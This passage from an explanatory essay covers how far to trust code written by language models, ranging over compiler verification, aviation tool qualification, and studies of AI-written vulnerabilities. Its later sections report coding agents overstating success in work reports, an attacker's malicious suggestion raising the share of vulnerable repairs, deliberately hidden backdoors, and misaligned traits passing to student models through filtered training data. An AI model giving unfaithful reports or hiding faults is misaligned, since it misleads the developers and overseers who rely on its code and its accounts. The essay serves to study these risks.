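1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler that should do whatever the source code specifies.
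2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Have the suspect compiler translate its own source code too, and compare the two translations.

If the suspect compiler adds nothing that isn't in its source code, the two translations should be identical bit for bit, because two compilers that behave the same way have translated the same text. Any addition will make the translations differ. The method fails if translation involves any randomness, or if the second compiler adds the same thing. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to examine the source.

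Supporters of bootstrappable builds try to avoid relying on an existing compiler by starting with a program so small that a person can inspect every byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable program, and continue until they have a modern compiler. In 2023, the GNU Guix project announced that it could build its software collection starting from a 357-byte program, although it still needed an existing operating system and some helper programs to run the process.

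Lean's developers have used a second compiler in a similar way. The proof about con-leche does not cover the compiler that translates it, so Breitner had AI rewrite con-leche in Rust and prove that the new version, con-ron, performs the same checks. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same fault, so a false proof that got past one version would probably fail with the other. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Dozens of people had also compiled the proof on their own computers and obtained the same exported file, so a fault in any one machine can't explain the result.

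## When evidence about the generator still matters

Someone who accepts a machine-checked proof doesn't need to know how reliable its author is, because the check is thorough. Most programs get weaker checks, and the weaker the check, the more it matters who or what wrote the program. Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because they use software tools to help write and test the programs that fly aircraft. Their rules determine when checking a tool's output is enough and when they must also examine the tool.

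### The rule for tools in aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools used in making it. Neither is compulsory, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way to comply with its regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). *Qualifying* a tool under these standards means gathering enough evidence about it to rely on it for a particular aircraft system.

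According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by a group of the standards' users, engineers have to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by the standards and does so "without its output being verified". This rule covers tools that write code as well as tools that look for errors. Engineers don't have to qualify a code-writing tool if they verify all of its output independently of the tool.

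Most aircraft projects don't qualify their compilers. A faulty compiler could put an error into any program, but engineers test the compiled software anyway. If a tool turns diagrams into source code and nobody compares the code with the diagrams, the tool has to meet 76 objectives for the most critical software. Most tools only look for errors. They have to meet 14 objectives, and their users need no evidence about how they were developed. This difference makes sense because a tool that only looks for errors can miss a fault but cannot create one. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* describes an intermediate case, in which an error-finding tool may need stricter qualification because engineers trust it enough to skip some other check.

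This regulation applies the argument from checking, which covers a language model as easily as a compiler. But "verified" means only that engineers have done the checks the standard requires, which may fall well short of a proof. Random testing found silent errors in every ordinary compiler that researchers tried, and engineers on aircraft projects accept testing as the check on their compilers.

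The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, follows similar reasoning but asks for an estimate of how good the checks are. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch explain in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* that engineers first ask whether a tool failure could introduce a dangerous fault into the product or hide an existing one. If it could do neither, the tool needs no further attention. Otherwise, they list the ways the tool could fail and look for a later step that would catch each failure. For example, a program that compresses files for release might corrupt one, but engineers can unpack the archive and compare every file with the original.

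The result is a tool confidence level. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains that engineers must qualify a tool unless they have high confidence that something will prevent or detect its errors. A language model that writes code for brakes could introduce a dangerous fault, so its level depends entirely on the later checks. The same model might need no qualification in one project and a great deal in another. The weak point is the estimate of how well those checks work, because careful reviewers miss a lot and engineers can easily overrate their own reviews.

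### Regulators and language models

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has applied the rule to AI with little change. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It said that if people rely on outputs in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This passage concerns AI tools in general, and EASA has no detailed rules for language models yet. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI cover other kinds of machine learning and leave generative AI for a later extension.

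Other standards are on the way. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a workshop on safety-critical software, lists ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), also slides from that workshop, concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. It argues that qualification assumes a predictable tool, while a model's results are probabilistic, and it questions whether anyone can explain how a model reached its output.

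These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could qualify a language model, but not to reject a program it has written. The finished program won't change unless somebody changes it, even though the model might write something different tomorrow.

Repeating a model's qualification would also be a lot of work. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a paper about machines controlled by software, points out that engineers have to requalify each new version of a tool, which is slow and expensive. A developer might well replace a model before engineers finished qualifying it.

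It seems more practical to leave the model unqualified and qualify a checker instead. DO-330 includes a frequently asked question about using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Engineers must then trust the checker instead of the model. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that looks for errors by mathematical analysis, explains that engineers would have to qualify the tool before certification could depend on its results. Its developers are still improving it quickly, so each release that changes its capabilities might need qualifying again.

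*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality plan for a family of nuclear engineering simulation programs at Idaho National Laboratory. The plan requires an independent human reviewer, and the researchers hold that no AI agent can fill that role, even one told to look for faults. One argument for the rule is that if similar models write both a program and its tests, both may share the same errors, a risk that Bhave and colleagues also raise. This is a better argument than claiming that a person is always the better reviewer, since people miss faults too.

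### What a good author is worth in tests

The idea behind the aviation rule also works as arithmetic. Suppose a program is either faultless or fails at random once in 1,000 runs, and let P be the probability that it is faultless before anyone tests it. A faultless program passes every run, while a faulty one passes N runs in a row with probability 0.999^N. After N clean runs, the probability that the program is faultless is therefore

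$$\frac{P}{P+(1-P)\times 0.999^{N}}$$

Someone who knows little about the author might start out 50% confident that a program is correct, while someone who has seen the author write hundreds of similar programs, nearly all of them correct, might start at 99%.

| Clean runs | Starting from 50% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.99995% |

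After 1,000 runs, the author's record still matters a lot, because the chance of a fault is 27% in one column and 0.4% in the other. After 10,000 runs it hardly matters, because both chances are tiny. The 3/N rule leaves out the starting probability based on that record, which is why it could not give the probability that a program is reliable.

In this example, the author's better record is equivalent to about 4,600 clean test runs, because that is how many it takes to raise the probability from 50% to 99%. If the possible fault appears only once in a million runs, the same record is equivalent to about 4.6 million clean runs, and 10,000 clean runs would raise the probability from 50% to only 50.2%. If the fault is a backdoor that opens only when someone types a secret phrase, random tests will almost never find it, so clean runs barely change the probability.

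Knowledge about the generator matters most for rare or hidden faults, which tests are bad at finding. A proof that the code meets its specification can replace this knowledge if the specification rules out the fault. Without such a proof, people need good evidence about the generator from tasks similar to the current one.

### How often models write vulnerable code

Researchers have mostly measured security faults, and their figures vary widely. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 programming requests and ran two automatic scanners on the code they wrote. The scanners reported at least one weakness in 46% of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8 and 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other two models in between. Surikov also cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools, in which about 12% of the files contained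 a detectable weakness.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an even lower figure: 4.3% to 6.0% of the repairs that AI agents made to existing programs were vulnerable even though they worked.

These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different programs. Surikov's requests came from a collection in which each one invites a particular weakness, such as letting a user's text run as a database command. Ordinary requests offer fewer chances to go wrong. A scanner may also flag harmless code and miss a real weakness, so its findings are only a rough guide to how many programs an attacker could exploit. The figures also don't show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. A company deciding how far to trust a model would learn more from its own record of faults found in that model's code.

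The figure for working repairs is particularly useful because tests of whether a program works usually don't check whether it can be broken into, so passing them is little evidence of security. If a company accepted 200 such repairs because they worked, it should expect about 9 to 12 of them to be vulnerable, and the test results wouldn't show which. The company would at least know from the evidence about the generator that a security check is probably worth the cost.

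Surikov also had the models repair their code. In 15–22% of cases, the repair introduced a kind of finding that the original code did not have, so a repaired program needs another scan before anyone relies on it. The number of findings fell by 42% overall when the model received a second model's review and some general guidance, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. But the same scanners were then used to evaluate the result, so some of the extra improvement may come from code that avoids scanner findings without being safer.

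Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's code had the fewest remaining scanner findings after repairs made with the scanners' help. Someone who uses a model in such a loop therefore needs the fault rate of the whole generator, including the scanners and repairs, because the rate for the model alone can mislead them.

### When the request changes the quality

A generator's fault rate can also depend on details of the request that have nothing to do with the program. Otten, Reis and colleagues warn in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) that small changes in wording can substantially change what a model produces.

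In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The company gave the model a range of programming tasks, sometimes adding terms that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. Without such terms, 19% of the model's programs had severe vulnerabilities. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location did not change what the program had to do.

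CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow political rules might have had this side effect, but did not conclude that anyone had trained it to sabotage particular customers. The company, which sells security software, tried many combinations of terms, and the Tibet result was among the most striking, so it may overstate the effect. Even so, the result shows how careful testing on neutral requests could underestimate the fault rate for some users.

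An attacker can have a much larger effect. Nong and colleagues report that the share of working repairs that were vulnerable rose from 4.3–6.0% to 40.7% when an attacker added a malicious suggestion to the description of a fault. The model's weights were presumably the same in both cases, so knowing which model wrote a program is not enough to estimate how likely the program is to be vulnerable.

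None of this makes a program harder to inspect, but readers can use the prompts to tell which programs need closer inspection. The finished program usually contains no record of its prompt. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends that scientists publish their prompts and the name of the model that answered each one. If someone later discovers a bias in a model, other researchers can find the code it may have affected.

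### An agent's account of its own work

Agents often finish a task by reporting what they have done, and a busy developer may read the report instead of the code. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in 435 such reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

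The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the people waiting for the changes never received them. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it with the real program.

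The 37% figure is the share of reports that were unfaithful, not the share of programs that were faulty. An agent can miscount the files it created and still have created them correctly. "Unfaithful" also doesn't imply an intention to deceive, since the researchers included claims that might be true but that the agent had no good evidence for. Still, if more than a third of these reports contain a mistake, they are poor evidence that a program works.

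When users noticed a false claim, dealing with it took them another 4.3 messages on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These averages leave out false claims that go unnoticed, which may do much more harm.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's reports with its records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for such claims. Knowing which mistakes to expect helped. But a developer who can rerun the tests or try the plugin doesn't need to decide whether to believe the report.

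### Ruling out bad intentions

A model's record of accidental faults is weak evidence of whether it would deliberately hide one. The proposal to have language models write interpretable programs depended on the models not hiding backdoors their users cannot detect, so evidence about a model's aims would be valuable.

The best public attempt to provide such evidence is far from conclusive. In a risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not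 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR reviewed a claim about catastrophes rather than backdoors in ordinary programs, and it found no proof that the models were misaligned. But anyone relying on a model's alignment needs the kind of assurance that METR found missing. The reassurance METR offered will also weaken as models improve, because a more capable model would be better at hiding a fault.

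Evidence about the generator is weakest for deliberately hidden faults, which are also the faults that random tests are least likely to find. Someone who needs to rule out such a fault can ask for a proof or limit what the program can do, as Google does with its scheduling heuristic.

### One mistake in a thousand programs

The evidence so far has concerned one program at a time. But a popular model writes programs for many people, and a mistake it tends to make can end up in all of those programs. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several things fail together because they share a cause.

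Suppose a thousand companies each ask the same model for a program that gives customers a year's membership, and the model writes this line every time:

```python
expires = today.replace(year=today.year + 1)
```

The line works on every day except 29 February. On that day in 2028, it will try to create the date 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and all thousand programs will fail. Human programmers make this mistake too. Microsoft's cloud service Azure broke down on 29 February 2012 because its programmers had calculated an expiry date in much the same way.

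Suppose each program has a 1% chance of containing such a fault. If the faults are independent, about ten of the thousand programs will fail, and there is almost no chance that fifty or more will. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model has the habit, which would put the fault in every program. Then there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will. Both cases average ten failures, and someone who examines one program would estimate the same 1% risk in each. But a thousand payment systems failing on the same morning could cause a crisis, not just the nuisance of ten failed membership systems.

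If inspectors reliably recognise the fault, they remove it from every program they inspect, and the shared cause doesn't matter. The shared cause matters when each inspection leaves some doubt, because the remaining doubts are about the same possible fault. A thousand reports that each put the risk at 1% don't show whether those risks are independent or shared. To find out, someone has to know that one model wrote all the programs.

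Even programs written separately by different people fail together more often than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

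But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for the programs in their experiment. The programmers were students working on one unusual problem, so the tenfold difference may not apply elsewhere. Still, they were different people who shared no code, whereas a single model writing the same program 27 times uses the same weights each time, so its programs may also fail together.

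The texts would probably differ, as they did when Pelleriti and colleagues repeated their prompts, but different texts can contain the same mistake. Surikov repeated each request ten times and classified each repaired program as a pass, a partial improvement or a failure. On average, about 81% of the runs for a request ended in its most common result. This is only indirect evidence of repeated mistakes, because some requests are harder than others and two failures may involve different weaknesses. Still, it suggests that a second run of a model is less independent of the first than the varied wording might suggest.

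Having one model write many programs also has an advantage. If companies record which model wrote which programs, as Barnes recommends for science, a fault found in one program gives them a good reason to look for it in the model's other programs. If two programs must not fail together, such as a control program and its backup, companies could have different models write them and then test whether they fail on different inputs.

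### Code that a model learns from

A person can usually learn more about a program's behaviour from the program than from its author. This is no longer true if someone trains another language model on the program's text. Training on a program may be harmful even if running it is not, yet developers often train on code that passes its tests because it seems safe and useful for this.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) demonstrated the problem, first with numbers, where opinions are even harder to hide than in code.

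1. They took OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 nano and instructed it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and kept only answers that contained nothing but numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student, in various ways, for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with Python code instead of numbers. They used a stronger model to remove any program with even a subtle reference to the animal, but the students still picked up the teacher's preference.

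Harmful traits spread the same way as a fondness for owls. The researchers made another teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code. They collected its number lists and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, for example by recommending violence. The original model never did this, and students of normal teachers did it less than 1% of the time.

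This happens only if the teacher and the student start from the same base model, or from very similar weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists had contained a coded message about owls, a different model should have been able to learn it too. The lists seem to contain traces of the teacher's particular weights that affect only a student with nearly the same weights.

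Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the student has the original weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change in some direction d. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. Then the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly a multiple of Jd. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

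$$d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d=\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the result would no longer have to be a square. The theorem covers only one very small step, but the students in the experiments took many, so it makes the results less surprising without fully explaining them.

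Careful reading doesn't seem to reveal the trait. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect it in the data, and the models could not do so reliably. Showing a model the lists in its prompt, without training it on them, also didn't pass on the preference. Testing the code would not help either, because tests check what a program does when it runs, and the programs may all be correct.

Even here, the effect comes from the text itself. If a person had happened to type the same 10,000 programs, a student model trained on them would have changed in the same way. But nobody can see the effect by examining the text, so the best available evidence is the text's origin. A developer needs to know which model wrote the code, what traits that model had, and whether it shares a base with the model they are about to train.

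The experiments are more extreme than most real training, since every example came from one teacher with one deliberately added trait. In practice, developers mix code from many sources, which may weaken the effect. But the shared base model is realistic, because a company may well use one version of a model to write training data for another that starts from the same weights. That company has more reason to investigate the model that wrote its training code than a company that trains an unrelated model on the same files.
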